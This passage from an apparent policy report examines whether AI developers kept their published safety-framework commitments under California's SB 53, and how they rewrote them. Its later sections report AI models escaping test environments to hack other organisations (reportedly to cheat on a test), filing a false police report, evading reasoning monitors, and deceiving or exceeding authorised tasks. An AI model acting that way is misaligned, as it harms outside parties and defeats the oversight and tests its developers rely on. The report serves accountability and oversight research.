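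OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently within one document. It assumed that the model had High cyber abilities but lacked long-range autonomy, though it wasn't certain of either. If it had assumed that the model had both, the safeguards would have been required under either reading of the clause.

Whether OpenAI breached its commitment is disputed, though the text tends to support the view that it did. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

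Whether a breach would also have been illegal depends on which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time. Since May 2026 it has been the Frontier Governance Framework, according to that document's own text. In February the law was already in force, but the Frontier Governance Framework did not yet exist. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding, and in the replies that Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the clause meant but not whether the law covered it. The Preparedness Framework is therefore the most likely candidate for those months, though this is not certain.

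### The same clause in July, and the duty to halt

The argument about autonomy resumed in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. OpenAI had already classed GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so even on the reading the company had defended in February, it now seemed to need the misalignment safeguards for internal use. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where those safeguards were.

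The July events involved stronger models, so they don't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier. But OpenAI can no longer excuse the later models by saying they lacked it. OpenAI's reply to Nolan doesn't show whether the company had adequate safeguards in place by July. In it, OpenAI promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

Johnston, Calvin and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also raised the more serious possibility that the models had reached the Critical level. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI didn't answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical.

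Johnston thought that a plain reading of the framework put the models at Critical, but he saw room for argument. One route to the threshold requires unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the July attack may not have used any of the most severe kind. The other route requires a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and doesn't mention severity levels. The July attack seems closer to that description, but someone would still have to decide whether the method was new enough and the target well enough defended. The claim that OpenAI should have halted is disputed, and the framework gives nobody outside the company the power to settle it.

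The halt may also be less strict than it appears. The clause requires OpenAI to stop only until it has *specified* the right safeguards, so the company could end the halt by finishing a document. A separate section does require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but the same difficulties with "sufficiently" apply there.

In that section, OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still preparing the new version nearly two weeks after finding that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI didn't break a commitment, because it had only stated an expectation, but it didn't have the improved rules ready by the time it had planned.

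### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its model spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

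The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of Deep Think. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, presumably those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). When the group asked again, Google said that it had also carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

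A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. The Midas Project suspects that the new Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the public had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of an older one. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, gives this some support by describing the Deep Think upgrade as the new model's "technical foundation". That phrase could mean that the two shared one underlying model, or only that Google had used the same advances in both.

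The jump in the reasoning score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the higher score comes from a mode that uses extra computing on each answer and the lower one from a model that doesn't. Part of the gap would exist even if the underlying model had not changed. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. Still, it would be hard to argue that an update with such a score did not materially improve performance.

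If so, Google had committed to an evaluation, and it says that it did one. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, covers testing but not publishing the results. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Google kept its promise in full without publishing anything or ran only a few quick checks that fell well short of what the framework means by an evaluation.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Google published one for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page shows nothing between Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. If the Midas Project is right about which model Deep Think was running on, Google's report was a week late. An internal record of which model answered Deep Think users on 12 February would show whether the Midas Project is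 right.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not following its Frontier Governance Framework, which by that summer was the company's framework under California's AI safety law. The framework sorts models into tiers from 1 to 3 for most of the risks it covers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tier for any of its major releases under the framework: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of the law during the year.

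OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices match the requirements of particular laws.

In its framework, OpenAI commits to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to reviewing the tiers when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. Forlini's article therefore overstates the commitment when it says OpenAI promises to assign each new model a tier in all four of the framework's risk categories. OpenAI also commits to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but doesn't say that the details will include the tier, so leaving out the tiers isn't clearly a breach.

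The omission hardly matters for two of the risks. The Tier 3 description for cybersecurity has almost exactly the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, and the Tier 2 description for biological and chemical weapons matches its definition of High. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, any reader with both documents could work out that it belonged in Tier 3.

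The Preparedness Framework has no category that matches loss of control. It covers AI that speeds up AI research, which is part of the problem, but not whether people could still direct the model or shut it down. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model could evade such monitors when testers told it to try. That finding bears directly on the tier, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI decided the evasion wasn't reliable enough for Tier 2 or never considered the question.

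The Midas Project's case is stronger on this narrower point. The public summaries that SB 53 requires cover catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading its developer's control. Under OpenAI's framework, the model report for the EU Code and the transparency report for California are the same document. If that report contains the assessment of loss of control, a summary of the assessment ought to be public.

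OpenAI could answer that the system card contains such a summary. The card discusses Astra's ability to evade monitoring and reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The law doesn't require a summary to include a tier or a heading. It is disputed whether those passages are enough, and it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally. An official could find out whether it did with one request, since the framework calls for OpenAI to document the results of its assessments.

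### When a company's own standards held it back

Companies have also acted in ways that commercial interests alone do not obviously explain. These cases need the same scrutiny as the accusations, because a company can announce restraint that required little sacrifice or that its framework did not cause.

The clearest example of a company keeping a commitment is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the model was below the threshold for stronger protections against misuse and theft, so it released the model with those protections, as its policy at the time required. A less careful company could have used the same evidence to argue that the model was below the threshold. The framework changed how Anthropic released the model but didn't stop the release, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic would have kept its much more expensive promise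 to pause.

GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in this list as well as in the list of alleged breaches. OpenAI required strong results on three cyber tests before it would consider a model High. Its previous coding model had fallen short on consistency, but the new one passed all three. OpenAI said that passing was necessary but not sufficient, so it could have argued that the model was still below the threshold. Instead, it treated the model as High, which meant monitoring requests for signs of cyberattacks and requiring frequent users of the riskier abilities to verify their identity.

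That choice also triggered the clause that the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking. If OpenAI had been less cautious and rated the model below High, the clause would not have required misalignment safeguards, and OpenAI would not have faced the accusation. A regulator who looks only at broken commitments could encourage companies to avoid findings that trigger those commitments.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. eWeek reported that the pause would last while the company strengthened its safeguards and worked on the new version of its framework. OpenAI also tightened its test environments and limited what its research systems could access. Pausing training is expensive, and few companies have announced that they have done it.

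Whether OpenAI paused because of its framework is less clear. The pause followed the July break-in, which would have given any company reason to check its systems. It applied to one run, not to all development, and OpenAI released Astra about two weeks later. The public evidence fits two accounts. In one, Astra had already reached Critical and OpenAI hadn't yet specified suitable safeguards, so the framework required a wider halt. In the other, OpenAI had specified them, so the framework required no halt and OpenAI did more than it had promised.

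The following month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

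In one respect this is the strongest case of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a release and not just some of a model's features. But a regulator can't learn from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 which standard the model failed. The framework mentions "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception as something OpenAI could cite in a safeguards report, but it sets no pass mark. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want to pay for an agent that misleads them and wanders off its task. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the published framework made OpenAI do so.

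### Why the public record is lopsided

A count of these cases would be very weak evidence of how often companies keep their commitments, because of how each case came to light.

| Case | Verdict | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 exceeds xAI's limit on lying | Broken | xAI published the score |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards | Disputed | OpenAI described its monitoring in the system card |
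| OpenAI's duty to halt in July 2026 | Disputed | OpenAI disclosed the break-in |
| New evaluations for Gemini 3 Deep Think | Impossible to tell | The Midas Project noticed a high benchmark score |
| Risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | No clear promise to publish; internal assessment impossible to tell | The Midas Project noticed a gap in the system cards |
| Anthropic's stronger protections in 2025 | Kept | Anthropic announced them |
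| OpenAI's paused training run | Restraint, but impossible to tell whether the framework required it | OpenAI announced it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Restraint, but impossible to tell whether the framework required it | Press reports and an OpenAI executive |

Watchdogs look for failures, as they should, so the Midas Project has no reason to write up the many times a company ran a promised test and published the result. Companies, by contrast, announce a pause or an extra safeguard because it makes them look responsible, but seldom announce that they considered one and decided against it. Neither reports the routine decisions that outsiders never hear about, such as cutting a test short or delaying a release by a month because a reviewer wasn't satisfied.

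The failures that become public aren't a representative sample of all failures. Outsiders caught xAI because its framework set a numerical limit on dishonesty and its model card reported a score above that limit. If the framework had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", or if xAI had left the score out of the model card, outsiders could not have shown that it broke its commitment.

Counts of known breaches can be badly misleading. Suppose two hypothetical companies each make 200 decisions a year that their frameworks cover. The first makes precise promises and publishes nearly everything, and outsiders spot all 6 of its breaches. The second makes vague promises and publishes little, and outsiders spot only 3 of its 60 breaches. The first company has twice as many known breaches and the worse reputation, although the second breached its framework ten times as often.

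OpenAI's three appearances among the alleged breaches are weak evidence that it behaves worse than its rivals, because it releases many models, publishes long system cards and gets a lot of attention. They are also weak evidence that it behaves better than the record suggests, since its undisclosed decisions could be better or worse than the disclosed ones. The cases do establish that companies sometimes release a model in clear conflict with their own published conditions, as xAI did. They also establish that when the conflict is less clear, the company's interpretation of its own clause prevails, at least until a regulator or court gets involved.

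A regulator can avoid most of this distortion by choosing which promises to check before learning whether any were kept. Wang and colleagues did this by scoring every signatory on every indicator, but they could search only the companies' websites. An official with access to internal records could take all the releases in a year, list what the framework required for each, and look for evidence that the company did it.

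Companies may already hold records that show whether they kept some of their commitments. In its 2025 frameworks, xAI says that it may publish regular reviews of its adherence, and lets employees report breaches anonymously. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reported breaches of the Preparedness Framework, and to draw up a plan to fix any departures from the EU Code found in its yearly assessment. These records would include failures that no watchdog could have spotted. They would still omit anything the company hadn't noticed or had decided to count as compliance, as OpenAI did with the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

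## How frameworks are rewritten and split into voluntary and legal versions

A company that finds a clause in its framework inconvenient can dispute its meaning, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, or rewrite it. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, but only the version currently in force. A promise to run a laboratory trial before every release offers no protection if the company can delete it a week beforehand. The value of the legal duty therefore depends heavily on how freely a company can change its framework and how soon outsiders learn of the change.

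### Who can change the text

California leaves companies almost entirely free to rewrite their frameworks, because the state can't reject a change. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes but sets no standard for the justification, so a company could apparently drop a practice just because its competitors don't follow it.

The companies' own rules differ from the law mainly in timing and in who has to agree.

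| | Who is involved in a change | When it becomes public | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Left to the company | Within 30 days, if material | Required for material changes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose it; the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board | By the day it takes effect | Must record the differences, not the reasons |
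| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The legal department oversees it; two boards see material changes | Within 30 days, if material | Required for material changes |

Anthropic's rule prevents a period in which the company has changed a promise but still shows the old one on its website. OpenAI's boards receive material changes "for oversight", but the framework doesn't require the boards to approve them.

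### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Until February 2026, the central promise of Anthropic's policy was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). If Anthropic couldn't build those measures in time, it would have to wait, whatever its competitors did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original explanation that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

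Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In it, Anthropic promises only the measures it expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do, and turns the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If protections aren't ready | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise no duty to delay |
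| Protections for more dangerous models | Standards that Anthropic had to meet | Company plans, with stricter recommendations for the industry |
| Goals for better protections | No public roadmap required | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's abilities and on its safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on overall risk, including some models used only inside Anthropic |
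| Outside checks | A roughly annual review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus outside review of a Risk Report that covers highly capable models and has significant redactions |

Anthropic now promises less, but the disclosures it has added are useful to a regulator. In each Risk Report, it has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and list noteworthy cases in which its practice differed from what the previous report described.

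Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it dropped the promise before circumstances had tested it.

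In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. He reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard these policies "once they become inconvenient".

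Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He adds that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think the company was binding itself. Well before the change, a critic had argued in the discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic's presentation of it was misleading in practice.

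Saying that Anthropic "broke its commitments" seems too strong for the policy itself, because openly changing a promise before it falls due isn't the same as breaking it. Version 3.0 is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed, because their clause on not developing or deploying a model doesn't mention competitors.

GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

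### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix to version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could dramatically speed up AI research. PC Gamer overlooked this appendix when it reported that Anthropic had replaced its references to pausing with softer language.

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
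- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument. It will then match those competitors' safety or wait until it can.

Suppose that Anthropic and four competitors are all close to building such a model. Three of the competitors have excellent safeguards and the fourth is careless. The promise does not require Anthropic to delay in this case, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful.

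Anthropic also needs "clear" or "strong" evidence before either duty under the competitor clauses begins. It judges that evidence itself, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies. Doubt about other companies is therefore a reason to carry on, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution when they couldn't rule out that a model had reached a danger threshold.

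Other companies have competitor clauses too. Stelling and colleagues found that several measure their risk relative to competitors, as Meta does with its "uniquely enable" threshold. This could let standards fall across the industry even if no company decides to lower them.

Anthropic sets conditions on this kind of reasoning. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. A regulator could ask to see this comparison. If the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

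### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some changes tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and by requiring Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. Another loosened it by promising the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because of the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth.

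Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy added that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is fair, since it could already choose to pause.

Anthropic also rewrote two of its thresholds. In version 3.0, a model reached the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, a model must be able to substitute for scarce specialists, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. The threshold therefore now requires greater ability but less harm. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about.

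The following month, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the new threshold, although it believed that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the February wording, that level of help might have put the model over the threshold, depending on how destructive the weapons would be. Someone who read only the June judgment would not have known that Anthropic had changed the threshold in May. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to get a particular result, and crossing the threshold would no longer have required it to pause.

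The second rewritten threshold covers AI that automates AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress fit into one. If the amount of computing used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, training becomes nine times as effective. At double the pace, it would become 81 times as effective (9 × 9) in a year.

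Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, added that the threshold isn't met when overall progress is only steady or slowing, even if AI tools greatly speed up research, because other factors may be cancelling out the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet just as it was about to reach it.

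Under version 3.4, meeting this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, to logging all its critical AI development work and to testing its models' alignment systematically. It commits the company to a pause only if one of the competitor clauses applies. The first clause might apply, since it covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only if Anthropic believes it has a clear lead.

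On 30 November the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. He also proposes laws that would apply similar rules to everyone, which fits the company's argument that it can't carry such burdens alone.

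Nine months after Anthropic stopped promising to hold models back, it showed that it was willing to do so voluntarily. The voluntary pause is still much weaker than the old commitment, because it covers releases but not training and Anthropic could end it at any time without breaking any rule. Amodei also considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

### One document for the law and another for the company

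SB 53 didn't apply directly to any of these rewrites, because the Responsible Scaling Policy isn't Anthropic's legal framework. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said this document would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. OpenAI made the same split in May with its Frontier Governance Framework.

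| Document | Status | Risks missing from the company's other document | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Legal framework | Cyberattacks; radiological and nuclear weapons | Risk tiers, an approach to safeguards, protection of model weights, incident response |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Automated AI research, as a threshold of its own | Risk Reports, the Roadmap, outside review, delay in two situations |
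| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Legal framework in California; public summary for the EU Code | Harmful manipulation; most of loss of control | No deployment above "acceptable" risk, a written justification, a changelog |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary, at least since May 2026 | None, since the legal framework covers AI self-improvement under loss of control | A halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards; misalignment safeguards before heavy internal use |

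The legal documents cover more kinds of risk than the voluntary ones, and they also cover smaller disasters. OpenAI's legal framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths, while its Preparedness Framework focuses on those with thousands. Anthropic uses the word "catastrophic" in its voluntary policy only for dangers such as existential threats, and uses the legal definition in its compliance documents.

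The strongest promises are mostly in the voluntary documents. For example, OpenAI's promise to halt is in its voluntary framework but not its legal one. The legal framework does state that a model "may be approved for continued development" where the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could argue that this makes acceptable risk a condition of development, but OpenAI could answer that the sentence permits development without setting a condition.

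Gallagher writes that the Midas Project objects to this arrangement because it considers Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, the group says. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

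The companies give a more innocent explanation. Anthropic wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the worst dangers rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework defines catastrophic risk differently from the laws and doesn't depend on their computing thresholds. It also wants the framework to advance the science of managing severe risks.

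These are reasonable grounds for having two documents. A research team should be able to revise an experimental threshold without asking a lawyer whether it has changed a legal duty. But different definitions don't explain why OpenAI left its promise to halt development out of the legal version, since it could have copied the promise and limited it to the models the law covers.

SB 53 also covers the voluntary documents in part, because it bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that a filter was running when it wasn't, the attorney general might have a case. A sincere promise that a company later abandons is different, because it wasn't false when the company made it. OpenAI's legal framework also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of the company's decision process,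 so a regulator could try to argue that those details are binding, though nobody has tested that argument in court.

The split matters most when a company breaks a promise that is still in its text, since California can then penalise only a breach of the legal document. It would have mattered much less for Anthropic's pause commitment. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, the company could have removed the commitment lawfully, because it published the new version and its reasons the day the change took effect. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon such practices "quietly". The law does make that harder, but a company can still abandon them publicly.

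### Does the law make companies promise less?

Gallagher concludes that if the most safety-conscious company responds to a binding law by minimising its commitments, the others will do the same. SB 53 gives them a reason to, because a company that writes a precise promise into its legal framework risks a fine for breaking it and gains nothing under the law for making it.

If this were the main reason for weaker promises, they should have weakened mostly in legal documents and mostly after the laws arrived. The record fits that only in part. Anthropic dropped its pause from a voluntary document, where California couldn't have fined it for a breach, and it blamed competition. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had weakened a commitment before SB 53 became law. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside testers try to break its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give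 outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It gave no clear reason, so outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had learned something or simply wanted fewer obligations. (The company could also have kept up the testing and stopped promising it.)

xAI's limit on lying, which the company broke, then copied into its legal framework and later dropped, is a more ambiguous case. The exact number may have become a liability, or xAI may have come to agree with critics that the test was a poor measure of catastrophic risk.

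The alternative explanation is that companies are learning which promises make sense. Anthropic's review of its first year, published in October 2024, shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. The company admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had led to rushed tests. It also admitted that some evaluations weren't designed to establish the safety margin its policy required, and removed the fixed margin because the science couldn't yet support one. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes also meant that what had been shortfalls would now comply with the policy.

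A company that revises its framework because of what it has learned should tighten some promises as well as loosen others. Anthropic's changes fit this pattern better than xAI's. The same 2024 revision added a threshold for AI research and new internal reports, and the 2026 revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. But learning doesn't explain very well why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because its main argument was about competitors, not about whether pausing would make its own models safer.

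This evidence suggests that Anthropic dropped its strongest voluntary promise because of competition, and that legal liability helps explain why companies keep their most demanding promises out of their legal documents. Some of the technical changes probably reflect learning. But the sample is small, with pairs of documents from only two companies, and without SB 53 there would probably be no compliance frameworks to compare. The law may have produced thin documents without making any company's voluntary policy thinner.

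### What a version history can show

A regulator with every version of a framework can establish which promise was in force on a given day, which is the first thing an enforcement case needs, and can compare the dates of changes with the dates of tests and releases. On 14 May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It released Claude Opus 4 under that standard the same month. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but a change so close to a release justifies asking to see the internal discussion that preceded it.

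Past assessments also become easier to check. An official could judge the test results for Claude Mythos 5 against both wordings of the weapons threshold. If the model passes under one wording and fails under the other, the official knows that the result depends on the definition and can ask what evidence supported changing it.

Changes to Anthropic's policy are unusually easy to trace because the company keeps old versions online and its August Risk Report has a section on changes to the policy. Most of the small revisions since May 2025 come with marked-up copies that show each edit. Version 3.0, by far the largest revision, has no marked-up copy on the same page, and its changelog entry is a single sentence with a link to the reasoning, so readers have to compare it with the previous version themselves.

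Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a good example of how to record a single promise. In February, the company set a goal of matching or beating its bug bounty participants, outsiders it pays to find ways around its safeguards, by 1 January 2027. It declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. Because the archive preserves the original wording, readers can see that the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison Anthropic describes used bounties on its biological weapons filters. The difference may not matter, but readers can now ask about it.

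Some changes to a framework never appear in its version history. OpenAI explained in a system card what its misalignment clause had meant, which changed how outsiders understood the clause without any edit to the framework. Anthropic disclosed its November threshold decision in an amended prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. An official who monitored only the policy would have missed the decision.

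## What the 2026 AI hacking incidents showed about the disclosures

Companies write their own frameworks and system cards, so a regulator who compares these documents with each other is still relying on the companies' word. In 2026, models that four companies were testing got into other organisations' systems. People outside the companies also saw some of these events, which made the events an unusually good check on what the companies had written.

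### The incidents

In July, hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, September 2026). Four nonprofits list more cases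 in a lawsuit against five AI companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). In one case, an agent gained access to an Australian government health database, and in another, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false report. None of these accounts mentions a death or an injury.

### Dangers the companies had already named

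All four companies had written about dangers of this kind before the summer.

| Company | What its documents covered beforehand | Where the coverage stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, loss of control, and heavy internal use of models good at hacking | It didn't say how much risk was acceptable |
| Anthropic | Cyberattacks, in its legal framework | Its voluntary policy, which holds its strongest promises, has no threshold for cyberattacks |
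| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks and misalignment | In 2025 it called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and set no acceptable level of risk for them |
| Meta | Cyberattacks and, by June 2026, loss of control | Its 2025 threshold, whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, fits misuse by people better than a model acting on its own |

OpenAI had even disclosed a relevant weakness. In February's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it had admitted to reviewing the model's internal actions only after the fact. A reader of that card might have expected OpenAI to notice an escape late. In July, by its own account, OpenAI didn't notice at all until Hugging Face told it about the attack. That account appears in the state's lawsuit against the company, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which also alleges that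 OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks. So the incident exposed a worse problem than the one OpenAI had disclosed. (The card was about staff using a coding model, though, and OpenAI may have monitored its test environments differently.)

In Anthropic's incidents, the company had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This is the opposite of the familiar worry that models can recognise a test. A check for models that behave better under observation could easily miss a model that behaves recklessly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

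Naming a risk in a framework is evidence that the company has thought about it, but not that its protections work. It can also hurt the company later by making it harder to claim surprise. California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

### What the documents left out

The largest omission was containment of models during testing, which is not among the nine parts that METR found in companies' frameworks. Most frameworks cover the security of model weights, but this mostly means preventing theft rather than containing the model. The usual sequence of test, threshold, safeguard and release rests on the assumption that testing is a harmless measurement and that the danger comes later.

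One of METR's nine parts, drawing out everything a model can do, makes testing riskier because it can involve giving the model better tools and switching off the protections that make it refuse. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from models in training and experiments. *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (Arntz, 2026) summarises the state's complaint as being that OpenAI didn't compensate with stronger containment. On that reading, the state objects to testing these models in a poorly contained environment rather than to the missing safeguards themselves.

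The frameworks also leave out smaller harms. Even OpenAI's legal framework, which covers smaller disasters than its voluntary one, starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Arntz, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage from the incident. That is serious for Hugging Face but far smaller than the harms either framework was written to prevent. OpenAI could have followed both frameworks fully without making any specific promise about an incident of this size.

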